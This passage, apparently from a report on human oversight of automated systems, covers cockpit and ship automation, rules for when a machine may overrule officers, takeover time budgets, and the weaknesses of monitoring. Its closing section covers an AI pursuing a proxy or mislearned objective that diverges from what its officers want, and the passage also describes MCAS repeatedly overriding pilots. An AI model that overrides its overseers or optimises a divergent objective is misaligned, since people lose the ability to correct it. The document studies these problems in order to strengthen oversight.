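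The pilots formally had authority over MCAS throughout, but the software could undo each trim correction they made seconds later. Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to stay off if they disagree and to act only once for each steep-angle event. Pilots can now always counter it by pulling on the control column.

### When the pilot cannot act

F-16 fighters have a ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, for cases where the pilot is unconscious and cannot disagree with the machine. Its fixed recovery manoeuvre serves as a back-up controller. The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain map and acts "at the last instant", according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with the manufacturer. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft reaches a safe altitude, according to Asia Times. Pilots can also cancel a recovery.

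Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports a meeting between testers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) and an allied trainee who had passed out from high acceleration. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* says the system took over during that flight and rolled the aircraft upright. Fighter Sweep, an enthusiasts' website, quotes another article's figures for one rescue of a student. The instructor called "recover" three times, and the system acted during the third call, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft had been falling at roughly 1,000 feet a second, so it would have hit the ground in less than nine seconds, and it needed part of that time to pull out of the dive.

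Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither count is dated, but the higher one is probably later. AFRL also estimates that flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Both makers have a stake in the system, and a count of rescues leaves out any recovery that interrupted a pilot who was in no danger. Even so, a conscious pilot would have had little reason to object in the cases they count.

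| Case | What the people knew | What the machine measured | Time available | Could people override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The pressuriser was nearly full; they thought the relief valve was closed | Low pressure, on several channels | More than two hours until they isolated the leak | Yes, and they did |
| Überlingen | The Tupolev crew had two opposite instructions; the controller knew only his own | Distance by its own radio signals; height from each aircraft's altimeter | 36 seconds from the first TCAS command to climb or descend | Yes, because TCAS only gives instructions |
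| Qantas 72 | The captain knew his own display was unreliable | Wing angle from three units, one faulty | No real stall to prevent | Not for the first two or three seconds |
| 737 MAX | The Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS; the Ethiopian crew knew about the cutout switches | Wing angle from one faulty sensor | No real stall; 12 and 6 minutes from take-off to impact | Yes, but MCAS could start again |
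| F-16 | Nothing, if the pilot was unconscious | Position from GPS, and ground height from a stored map | Seconds | Yes, if conscious |

### Hard and soft flight limits

Aircraft designers disagree about how firmly a machine should resist a pilot's commands. Airbus's modern airliners have *hard limits*. As long as the computers are working normally, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back without the aircraft exceeding its maximum safe wing angle or about 2.5 times the force of gravity. Boeing gave the 777 *soft limits*, so the pilot feels growing resistance near the limit but can push past it.

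Hard limits help a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead, because she can pull all the way back without worrying about a stall. With soft limits, she has to judge how much resistance to push through. Soft limits help when exceeding the limit does less harm than staying within it. Their supporters often cite a 1985 China Airlines flight in which a Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around five times the force of gravity, which bent the wings, but everyone survived. However, the 747 had no such automatic protection, and a modern Airbus might have prevented the dive.

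Neither design fully protects an aircraft from bad data. In 2005, false acceleration data made a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitch up near Perth and climb about 3,000 feet before the crew regained control. The 777's pilots could disconnect the autopilot that was raising the nose, whereas the Qantas captain had to wait for the computers to stop commanding the descent. But he waited less than three seconds each time, so these cases are weak evidence for soft limits. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident records doesn't show which design is better either, because their aircraft differ in age, routes and crew training as well as in their limits.

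A designer can also make a limit's firmness depend on how good the data is. An Airbus drops some of its hard limits when its computers detect inconsistencies, as the Qantas aircraft did during its second pitch-down. This stops the computers from enforcing a limit they can no longer calculate. But it also removes protection from pilots who are already dealing with a failure and may not have noticed the change. The Air France 447 crew stalled their aircraft after losing stall protection in this way.

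### Inagaki's case for machine authority

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, argues that people should not have final authority in every situation, because in some emergencies they cannot use it. One of his examples is an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed, the pilots can stop on the runway, and above it they have to take off. If the engine fails just below that speed, they may have about a second to decide. Inagaki's analysis favours letting the machine decide when time is that short and the warning is reliable, and letting the pilots decide when they have more time or the warning may be false.

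He and his colleagues also proposed a step between levels 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The machine announces what it is about to do and then does it immediately, leaving no time for a veto. The announcement makes the action less surprising, which helps a pilot who has to take over afterwards, but it can't prevent a mistake.

The argument depends on a comparison of expected losses, much like the one for approvals. When the machine is about to act, let:

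- *p* be the chance that the hazard is real
- *m* be the chance that the machine's action would avoid it
- *q* be the chance that the officer would avoid it unaided
- *L* be the loss if nobody avoids it
- *W* be the loss the machine's action causes if there is no hazard

The machine should prevail when

p·(m − q)·L > (1 − p)·W

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* and *m* are both 0.9, *L* is 100 million and *W* is 1 million. If the officer has five seconds, she might have a 5% chance of avoiding the hazard. On average, letting the machine prevail then saves 0.9 × 0.85 × 100 million = 76.5 million and costs 100,000. With a minute, she might have a 95% chance, which is better than the machine's, so she should prevail.

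Now suppose she still has only five seconds, but a poor sensor lowers *p* to 0.3 and a false alarm would be as deadly as the hazard. The machine's action saves 25.5 million and costs 70 million, so the machine should not prevail even though the officer is too slow.

Resistance from an officer is also evidence. Suppose officers resist the machine in 5% of real hazards and 80% of false alarms. If *p* was 0.9 before she resisted, it falls to

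0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.36

An officer's firm push against a machine's action is evidence that the action is wrong. A machine can use this evidence by yielding, which the original MCAS failed to do more than 20 times on one flight. The evidence is much weaker if the officer is relying on a misleading instrument, as at Three Mile Island, because she may then resist correct actions almost as often as wrong ones.

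### A rule for machine precedence

Each part of the formula gives a condition that a company can check. The officer's chance of success depends mostly on the deadline, the chance that the hazard is real depends on the sensors, and the cost of a false alarm depends on what the action does. A machine may therefore prevail over an officer only if:

- the deadline is shorter than human reaction
- independent sensors measure the hazard
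- the machine's action leads to a safer state in every foreseeable case

MCAS meets none of the three conditions. Pilots normally have time to respond to a stall warning themselves, MCAS relied on one sensor, and pushing down the nose of an aircraft that isn't stalling can crash it. A reactor's automatic shutdown comes close to meeting all three, since some faults develop within seconds, separate channels measure them, and an unnecessary shutdown usually causes financial loss rather than deaths.

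The Three Mile Island operators could reach a switch within seconds, so under the deadline condition they should have prevailed. But they took more than two hours to understand what was happening. The deadline should therefore be compared with the time an officer needs to both understand the situation and act. A company could exploit this change by claiming that its officers never understand anything quickly enough. The NRC's solution seems better for slow emergencies. The machine starts the action, and officers may stop it once specified measurements show that stopping is safe.

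Injecting cold water into a reactor is not always safe either, because sudden cooling can crack a weakened vessel wall when the vessel is hot and under high pressure. Taken literally, the safer-state condition would rule out emergency cooling, and probably every other emergency action. A more reasonable rule would require designers to list the cases in which the action does harm, and then either block it in those cases or show that those cases are much rarer and less serious than the hazard. Airbus's two-second delay near the ground is an example of blocking.

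Qantas 72 shows a gap in the sensor condition. Its three units were separate and only one failed, but the software that combined their data had a weakness. The condition should therefore require that no single fault, including an intermittent one, can trigger the action. Auto GCAS has no separate sensor to confirm the ground height on its map, so it could respond wrongly to a new tower or a map error. The system is still worth having, because an unnecessary pull-up rarely does much harm, while missing a necessary one usually kills the pilot.

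TCAS satisfies the rule only if everyone involved must meet the deadline. A pilot can respond to its command in two seconds, as the Boeing's pilot did. But two crews and a controller can't agree on a plan in 36 seconds, so TCAS should prevail over the controller while the pilots keep control of their aircraft. An altimeter error could still mislead both TCAS and the controller, because controllers' radar displays normally show the same transponder heights that TCAS uses.

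The cases also suggest that precedence should end, a condition the rule lacks. Auto GCAS acts once and returns control, while the original MCAS kept reactivating on the same bad reading. A machine that an officer has overruled should not repeat the action without new evidence. While the machine prevails, the officer has no authority over that action, so under the rule of proportion she should not be held responsible for it.

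The rule rarely justifies letting a navigation system overrule the officer. In ten seconds, a small coastal ship at 12 knots travels about 60 metres, less than a typical ship's length, and has barely begun to change heading (illustrative figures). When there is too little time for the officer to react, there is usually too little time for the ship to respond. A collision avoidance system therefore has to act earlier, when an alert officer could also act, so the officer should be able to overrule it.

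The case for letting the machine prevail is stronger in engine protection. SOLAS requires main engines to shut down automatically when a failure, such as a loss of lubricating oil, could quickly destroy them. But it lets flag states permit an override, which makes sense because a ship drifting toward rocks may need to run its engine for five more minutes even if doing so ruins it.

### The override under the MASS Code

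For navigation, IMO's MASS Code comes down on the officer's side. Under paragraph 16.5, people should be able to override a navigation system from any location where control of navigation can be exercised. The means of override should be:

- simple to operate
- independent of the systems it controls
- able to give control immediately

Paragraph 4.28 defines an override as taking over control, so a button that only cancels the current turn does not qualify. An owner who follows the Code cannot give the navigation system power to hold the rudder against the master, even for three seconds. Even if a flag state waives paragraph 16.5, the general requirement in paragraph 8.7 still applies.

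A manual steering button is not independent if it relies on the navigation software to release the rudder, because the software may have frozen. A better design would use a switch that physically disconnects the computer from the steering gear and has its own power supply. The officer also needs a way to steer afterwards. The Ethiopian pilots had simple switches that worked immediately, but using them left the pilots with only a wheel they could not turn. Under paragraph 16.3.2, people should be able to operate the ship safely by other means if the navigation system fails. An owner should test those means at full speed and in heavy seas, when they are hardest to use.

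A simpler override is also easier to trigger by accident. An officer who leans on the switch could leave nobody steering. A cover over the switch reduces the risk but takes another second to open, so a loud signal and a clear display of who has control may be better. The signal should sound both when the officer takes control and when she gives it back.

The Code does not rank the places from which people can override the system. Its definition of override includes taking control from a remote operator, and under paragraph 13.4.3 dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control during an emergency alarm. If the officer on the bridge turns to port while an operator ashore turns to starboard, each with a working override, the ship has the same problem as the Tupolev. The company should write down a single order of precedence, such as the master first, then the bridge,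 then the shore, and build it into the equipment.

### Whether any learned system meets the rule

Every machine in these examples is a fixed controller, yet the engineers still missed an important case on Qantas 72. Showing that the action is safer in every foreseeable case is much harder with a learned controller, because designers can't list all the inputs that might trigger the action.

Automatic emergency braking in cars comes closest. Many systems use a learned component to recognise pedestrians, then brake faster than the driver could. The action is simple, and a car that stops is usually safer. But some cars rely on cameras alone, and drivers have complained of sudden braking for no visible reason, which is dangerous with a lorry close behind. These systems meet the deadline condition, but whether they meet the others depends on the car and the traffic.

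ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, is a borderline case. Its designers had a computer calculate the best advice for a large number of situations and store the results in a table. The table does not change in service, so engineers can test it. The pilot still flies the aircraft. For a version meant for drones, researchers replaced the table with small neural networks and mathematically proved that these had some safety properties. They could do this because the networks had only a few numerical inputs, such as distance and speed. A network that recognises boats in camera images has far too many possible inputs for such a proof to be practical today.

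There is no published case for letting any of the learned navigation systems on the Japanese ships overrule the officers. Language-model agents are a poor fit for that authority because they often take seconds to work out a step. In many emergencies brief enough to justify giving a machine precedence, they would be too slow, just as the officers would be.

A company can still use a learned system in such an emergency if the system only raises the alarm and a fixed controller takes the action. For example, a learned camera system might detect a person beside a ship's generator that is about to start. A fixed circuit could then block the start for 30 seconds, and an engineer could lift the block after checking the machine. If the camera is wrong, the start is usually delayed by only half a minute. But even that delay may be too long if the ship is about to lose power in a narrow channel, so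 the designers would have to list that case before letting the camera block a start.

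## Making sure officers can take over

An officer who has the right to overrule a navigation system may not have enough time to do so. Before giving her the job, a company can estimate how long she needs to take over, and then check the estimate in drills. This *takeover time* runs from the alert until the officer's action takes effect, so it includes the time the ship takes to respond after she turns the wheel.

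### A time budget

Suppose a ship is making 18 knots when its navigation system reports that it can't find a safe way past a fixed obstacle two nautical miles ahead. The ship will reach it in 400 seconds. In this illustration, the officer takes 30 seconds to notice the alert, 180 to understand the situation and 60 to decide what to do, and the ship needs another 120 to turn clear. Her takeover time is 390 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds to spare. If the obstacle is instead another ship coming head-on at 18 knots, the two will meet in 200 seconds, and she will be 190 seconds too late. The other ship may turn away, but her company can't rely on that.

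Researchers have collected figures that can replace some of these assumptions. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A master called from his cabin is in much the same position as a crew member called to an unattended bridge by an automated ship. On average, the masters said they need 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand enough to decide what to do. Nine said five minutes, and the longest estimate was ten.

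An operator who is already at the controls should be faster. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels which suggest that operators need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified scenarios. The table below uses these figures, but keeps the assumed 60 seconds for the masters' decision and 120 seconds for the ship's response.

| Who takes over | Seconds until she or he acts | Takeover time | Left before a fixed obstacle | Left before an oncoming ship |
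|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer in the example | 270 | 390 | 10 | 190 too late |
| Master called to the bridge, average | 234 | 354 | 46 | 154 too late |
| Master who needs five minutes | 360 | 480 | 80 too late | 280 too late |
| Slowest master | 660 | 780 | 380 too late | 580 too late |
| Operator at the controls, simplified scenario | at least 20 | at least 140 | at most 260 | at most 60 |

The masters estimated their times from memory, so measured times might be quite different. But the spread matters more than the average, because a company that plans for the average master will have its ship avoid the fixed obstacle with 46 seconds to spare, but hit it whenever one of the slower masters is on call. Choosing the most experienced master doesn't solve this, because Wróbel and colleagues found almost no correlation between experience and the time the masters said they needed.

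In the most stressful call they could remember, the masters had 8.1 minutes on average before it was too late to act. They had that long partly because an officer on the bridge had seen trouble coming and decided when to call. An automated ship has to do the same, and the company can work out how early:

alert distance ≥ closing speed × takeover time

For the officer in the example and an oncoming ship, this is 36 knots × 390 seconds, or 3.9 nautical miles. For the slowest master, it is 7.8 nautical miles.

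Some hazards only become visible much closer than that. If the cameras can detect an unlit fishing boat at half a mile, a takeover time of 390 seconds would limit the ship to 4.6 knots. An officer who is already keeping a lookout might need only 30 seconds in addition to the ship's 120, which would allow 12 knots. The owner can enter a figure like this in the task allocation summary to help define the "ample time" that the MASS Code calls for.

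### Buying time

Slowing down after the alert also helps, but less against an oncoming ship than against a fixed obstacle. If the ship could drop to 9 knots at once, it would have 800 seconds before reaching the fixed obstacle instead of 400. It would gain only 67 seconds against the oncoming ship, which would still be travelling at 18 knots.

*Foundation models on the bridge* proposes that an AI model which interprets camera images should choose a single cautious manoeuvre for the ship to follow between the alert and the officer's override, or none if it finds no good option. The officer can override the manoeuvre at any moment. This could be valuable when she is on her way to the bridge. However, if the navigation system issued the alert because fog had obscured its cameras' view, a second model using the same cameras may not be able to identify a safe direction either.

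People also act to gain time. Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency collision*, hid the bridge displays behind a whiteboard, then suddenly gave control of a ship to students, officers or captains. Among those who avoided a collision, the students and officers acted early because they judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, and wanted more time and distance. The captains took longer and acted once they understood it. A company that measures only how soon someone touches the controls would rate the captains worst. It should also record the purpose of the first action and when the person could correctly describe the situation.

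### Why monitoring is hard

The time budget assumes that an alert sounds. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider it more demanding to detect that an AI's behaviour is inadequate than to take over when it fails or reaches its limits. When the officer has to detect the problem herself, she may get no alert, and most of the time budget can pass before she knows anything is wrong.

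The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why taking over from automation is difficult. Designers automate what they can, which leaves people to do the tasks that were too hard to automate, monitor the system, and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. People also lose skills they no longer use. If engineers installed a machine because it decides better than a person, that person is poorly placed to check its decisions. Bainbridge adds that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may require the most spending on training.

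An experiment in a bridge simulator shows how poorly seafarers can monitor an autopilot. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), 60 seafarers kept watch for half an hour while an autopilot steered. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least a year at sea. They had paperwork to do, and alarms unrelated to the later compass fault sounded every five minutes. After twelve and a half minutes, the compass that the autopilot relied on began to drift, and the ship turned to port at one degree a minute. A second compass still worked. After another twelve and a half minutes, an alarm sounded because the ship was too far from its track.

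Only 18 of the 60 people recognised the fault in the 1,050 seconds before the exercise ended, and half of these needed the alarm. The fastest took 399 seconds. On the ship in the time budget, that would leave one second for everything else. Eight people switched the autopilot to the working compass, and three completed the diagnosis. A slow drift is harder to notice than an obstacle ahead, so 399 seconds is a poor estimate for other faults. But a navigation system could plausibly go wrong through small errors that build up slowly.

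Before the exercise, each seafarer had watched a five-minute video. Half saw one about staying aware of the situation and the danger of trusting automation too much, and 50% of this group recognised the fault. The other half saw one about how autopilots, electronic charts and radar work, and only 10% of them recognised it. This is a large effect for five minutes of training, but the seafarers entered the simulator straight after the video, so it may not last until the next voyage. There was also no untrained group for comparison. Those who missed the fault scored slightly better than those who recognised it on questions about the ship and its surroundings, so a company shouldn't use such a questionnaire to decide who can supervise an AI.

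Officers themselves have noticed overtrust. In a survey described in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), one seafarer complained, "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything." "Lazy" is unfair if years of reliable alarms have taught the crew that it can safely attend to something else. The habit becomes dangerous only when the system fails without an alarm.

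The evidence on boredom is weaker than Bainbridge's argument suggests. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise simulated ships and step in during emergencies, after watching passively for either five or 30 minutes. The longer wait affected their boredom but made little difference to their performance. Still, a watch at sea typically lasts four hours, and Bainbridge would expect attention to start failing only after about half an hour.

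### Air France 447

When ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, a warning and the feel of the aircraft alerted the crew at once. They had 4 minutes and 23 seconds before the aircraft hit the Atlantic. Noticing the problem used almost none of the time budget, but the crew never completed the next step, which was to understand what was happening.

The captain was on his rest break when the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain got back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute, and he had less than three minutes to work out why. The masters in Wróbel's survey would have needed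 nearly all of that time just to understand the situation.

The stall warning also became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell very low, the computers rejected the data they needed to detect a stall, and the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading recovered and the warning started again.

French investigators found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. This fits Bainbridge's point about lost skills, though these pilots may never have learned these skills. The accident is weaker evidence of overtrust, because the automation signalled that it was disconnecting. Crews of other Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control. The same handover can therefore succeed with one crew and end in a fatal crash with another,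 so a company can't treat a few successes as proof that it is safe.

### Whether more automation makes takeover worse

If automation wears away officers' awareness and skill, those with more automation should do worse when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this by combining 18 experiments to compare *degrees of automation*. The degree is higher when a machine takes on later stages of a function, such as deciding and acting, or does more within a stage. With a higher degree of automation, people did better at routine work and had less of it to do, but they knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

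Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation makes operators less aware of the situation and worse at handling failures. Licensed nuclear operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already presented four studies that left them disillusioned with level of automation models.

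One explanation is that the laboratory tasks were too simple. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues concede in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 18 experiments included few professional operators doing complex work. A nuclear crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues who check each other's work, any of which could make up for one person's loss of awareness.

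Wickens and colleagues think the nuclear study tested something else. Their most important objection is about what failed. In the simulator a valve failed to close, while the procedure system carried on working. A system that helps operators deal with faults should help them with a stuck valve, and more help may well be better. The 2014 analysis was about what happens when the helper itself fails. They have several other objections:

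- The awareness test asked which measurements were important, which an operator can know from training, and did not ask what the measurements were at that moment.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance in failures.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of touch, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

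Three of the four people who wrote this reply had also worked on the 2014 analysis, so they were defending their own result, but their first objection is still convincing. On the coastal ship, the distinction is between an engine failure, when a working AI can help the officer, and a wrong turn by the AI, which the officer has to notice and take over to correct. The nuclear result is encouraging about engine failures but provides little evidence about wrong turns.

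The nuclear crews are also not good evidence for a one-person watch, because a lone officer has professional training but no colleague who might ask why the ship is turning. In that respect, she is closer to a participant in a laboratory study.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants used two automated aids in a simulated air traffic control task. One highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and the other was more highly automated. The results suggest that having both can help when the more automated aid fails and the highlighting still works. When the highlighting failed too, participants were worse at detecting the more automated aid's failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to show them where to look. An owner who adds a second display to help officers catch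 the AI's mistakes should therefore check that the display doesn't get its list of vessels from the same AI.

### Warnings from an AI that is unsure

An AI system can shorten a takeover by warning officers before it reaches its limit. Antoine Marot, of the French grid operator RTE, and his colleagues have developed this idea for power grids. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes their agent, which sends the dispatcher an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in the action it would take. The alarm is meant to keep the dispatcher from losing track of what is happening. Marot's team also ran a competition in which agents had to operate a simulated grid and raise such alarms. Each alarm used up part of a limited budget representing the dispatcher's attention, so an agent could not do well by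 raising alarms constantly.

The budget matters because failures are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a navigation system fails once in 100 hours, warns before 90% of its failures, and gives a false warning every two hours. In 1,000 hours the officer will get nine true warnings and 500 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the warnings are true, so she will soon stop hurrying to the bridge. If the designers make the system less sensitive, it might give only 50 false warnings but warn before only six of the ten failures. About 11% of its warnings would then be true, but four failures would come without warning.

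A company can reduce this conflict by having the system first call the officer to the bridge to look, and only later prompt her to take over. She loses a few minutes if the warning is false, but if it is real, she can complete the slowest step in the time budget before the deadline is close. This works only if she looks every time she is called.

The AI will give no early warning when it is confident but wrong, for example when it has classified an unlit boat as a wave. An officer keeping her own lookout, or a monitoring system with separate sensors, has to catch that error.

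Another approach involves operators more in every decision, so that they are less likely to lose touch with operations. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator, presents a range of options with evidence for and against each. The dispatcher has to compare them rather than accept or reject a single recommendation. Its use in a control room shows that dispatchers can work with it, but does not yet show that they make better decisions or take over faster.

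Leyli-abadi's team belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Their framework also includes interfaces that require the person to contribute. For example, an interface could require a dispatcher to enter her own solution to an overloaded line before it displays the AI's. That would keep her in practice and let her company see how often she could have managed without the AI. Because it would take time, it suits planning for tomorrow's outages better than an emergency.

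### Supervising several ships

Much of the saving from remote operation depends on one person supervising several ships. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people performed worse with three ships than with one, and worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60. They also performed worse without a decision support system. If that system runs on the same software as the AI, one fault could disable both, and officers would have to take over without support.

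Experienced navigators did no better overall than people whose experience was in video games. This suggests that years on a bridge are not enough preparation for taking over a ship through a screen. It doesn't show that a company can hire gamers as masters, because the test covered short interventions and left out most of a master's work.

MUNIN, an early European project on unmanned ships, envisaged one operator for about six ships. There is little evidence for any particular number of ships per operator. A student thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, compared people monitoring one, three and six ships, but it had only 13 participants, with four or five in each group.

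A company can at least calculate how often two ships will need the operator at the same time. Suppose each ship needs her once every ten hours on average, for 20 minutes. While she is dealing with one ship, the chance that at least one of the others calls is

1 − e^(−(number of other ships) × (calls per hour) × (hours per call))

With six ships, this is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.1 × 1/3), or about 15%. With three ships, it is about 6%. If fog raises the rate to one call every two hours, the chance becomes 57% with six ships and 28% with three. These figures are illustrative.

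| Ships per operator | Chance of a second call, clear weather | Chance of a second call, fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 6 | 15% | 57% |

Even these figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the calls were independent. A bad software update or a broken communication link could make all six ships call in the same minute. If the operator needs 20 minutes for each ship, the sixth will wait 100 minutes. The company then needs either more operators close by or a fallback state that each ship can hold safely until the operator reaches it.

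The same calculation applies to a control room that runs several reactors or a dispatcher who supervises several agents on one grid. On a grid, the agents' problems are even less independent, because a line that trips in one agent's area can overload a line in another's.

### Handing over command

People are still better than alarms at telling an arriving officer what is happening, but a master called to the empty bridge of an automated ship would have only the alarms. Wróbel's team asked masters about the most stressful time they had been called to the bridge, and 37 rated how well they were informed. They rated the junior officer's handover effective in 27 cases and ineffective in one, and the bridge alarms effective in 18 and ineffective in 11.

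An alert that replaces an officer's briefing should therefore contain what a good officer would say:

- what the hazard is and where
- how long the master has before it is too late to act
- what the ship is doing now, and will go on doing until someone takes over
- which sensors have failed or disagree
- which manoeuvres the system has rejected, and why

Telling officers how much time remains is especially useful. The masters took about three minutes to respond whether or not the situation was urgent, and Wróbel and colleagues suspect that they hurry to the bridge first and find out how urgent it is when they arrive. A master who knows she has six minutes can spend a minute checking the radar before touching the controls.

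Each transfer of control must also be explicit on both sides. Pilots announce transfers aloud. When birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, Captain Chesley Sullenberger said "my aircraft" and his first officer replied "your aircraft". Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* presents their landing on the Hudson River as the product of decades of cockpit design and training. That is fair, but the crew were fully occupied with the climb when the birds struck and did not have to recover from hours of watching a machine. The flight is therefore better evidence for clear handovers than for takeovers from automation.

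A navigation system should likewise keep steering until the officer has physically taken control. If the officer doesn't respond, the system should call someone else, as bridge watch alarms on many ships already do. It should enter a fallback state while there is still time to reach one.

Command also passes between people when shifts change. Because the MASS Code allows only one responsible master at a time, a remote centre needs to record when each ship passes from one master to the next. If a master supervises six ships and each handover takes three minutes, the last handover ends after 18 minutes, and the company has to pay two masters for that time. The company should also let the outgoing master finish any close encounter before handing over that ship. Otherwise the new master's time budget starts in the middle of the encounter.

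### Drills without the AI

The surest way to find out whether officers can take over is to run an unannounced drill. The company switches off the AI's control, or has the AI report a failure, and times each step until the ship, grid or aircraft responds. A second officer who knows about the drill watches and can end it.

A ship's owner might hold the first drills in a simulator and later ones at sea, in open water with no traffic. A grid company can withdraw the agent halfway through a switching sequence in a training simulator that runs a copy of yesterday's grid, since it shouldn't experiment on its customers. Airlines and spacecraft crews also have good reasons to drill only in simulators.

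The drills should include hours when officers are tired, conditions that are difficult for the AI, and emergencies that nobody has suggested. When Wróbel's team asked masters for the most frequent reasons for calls to the bridge, none mentioned fire, but it came up when the team asked about the most stressful ones. A list of scenarios drawn up in an office is likely to have similar gaps.

Switching the AI off only tests how officers handle failures they can see. In the compass experiment, most of the seafarers missed the fault because the autopilot appeared to be working normally. A company should also run drills in which the AI keeps running but is wrong, for instance because one boat has been removed from its data. These drills should take place in a simulator, since an officer who misses the error at sea could hit the boat.

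The company should replace the assumed figures in the time budget with the slower drill results, because a budget based on the average officer would give about half the officers too little time. It should also interpret good results cautiously. If officers take over in time in all of 30 drills, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, since a crew that fails one time in ten has about a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row. Officers will also come to expect drills, so they will probably respond faster than they would to a real failure on an ordinary night.

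Drills can also uncover equipment that the officers didn't know they depended on. Suppose the owner switches off the navigation computer and the radar display goes dark because both use the same processor. The officer's right to override was much less useful than her company thought, and training could not have fixed that.

Officers also need practice between drills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow, because it was concerned that they were losing the skill. A shipowner could have each officer steer into port by hand a few times a month, and a grid company could have dispatchers work out some switching sequences themselves. This gives up some of the efficiency the company bought the AI for, a loss that Bainbridge would count as part of the AI's cost.

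If officers keep failing, the company can train them more, have the system alert them sooner, lower the ship's speed, put a second person on watch or give each remote operator fewer ships. If officers still can't take over in the time available, the company needs a fallback that works without them, or it should take the function back from the AI.

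## How the AI's objectives can differ from the officers'

Takeover drills prepare officers for an AI that fails, but an AI can also work exactly as built and still do something the officers don't want. Engineers can rarely write down everything that matters to the officers, so they give the AI a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity to optimize instead. For a ship's electrical plant, the proxy might be fuel cost plus a penalty for each blackout. A proxy like this may work well for months, long enough for the officers to start trusting it.

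### One generator or two

Suppose the owner of the coastal cargo ship lets a learned controller decide how many generators to run. Running one instead of two saves 80 dollars an hour. With one, the chance of a blackout is 1 in 10,000 an hour, and with two it is close to zero. The engineers set the penalty for a blackout at 50,000 dollars, so the AI counts the risk at

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 dollars an hour

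and runs one generator. The ship then enters a narrow channel, where a blackout would take away its steering a few hundred metres from the rocks. The master puts the loss there at 5 million dollars, or 500 dollars an hour, and wants two generators (all figures illustrative).

One generator is better by 75 dollars an hour under the AI's objective, but the master estimates that it is worse by 420 dollars an hour. No alarm sounds, because nothing has failed. The ship will almost certainly get through the channel and the log will show a small saving, so the owner may not find out for years that the penalty was too low.

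### Three faults that look alike

All the master can see is one generator running where she wants two. Three different faults could explain it:

- With a *skill fault*, the AI has the right objective but pursues it badly. The penalty is 5 million dollars, as the master would like, but the AI puts the chance of a blackout at 1 in a million, so it again counts the risk at 5 dollars an hour.
- With a *misstated objective*, the AI skilfully pursues an objective that its engineers stated badly. It estimates the risk correctly, and the mistake is the penalty of 50,000 dollars.
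- With a *mislearned objective*, the engineers stated the objective correctly, but training gave the AI a different one. Perhaps the cheapest choice on every training voyage was also the one with the fewest generators, and the AI learned to keep the number of generators down.

Engineers can tell these three faults apart by replaying the channel in a simulator. They first score the AI against its stated objective. If the objective is misstated, the AI scores well even though the master is unhappy. With either of the other faults, it scores badly, because the penalty in the objective is already 5 million dollars and running one generator is a poor choice.

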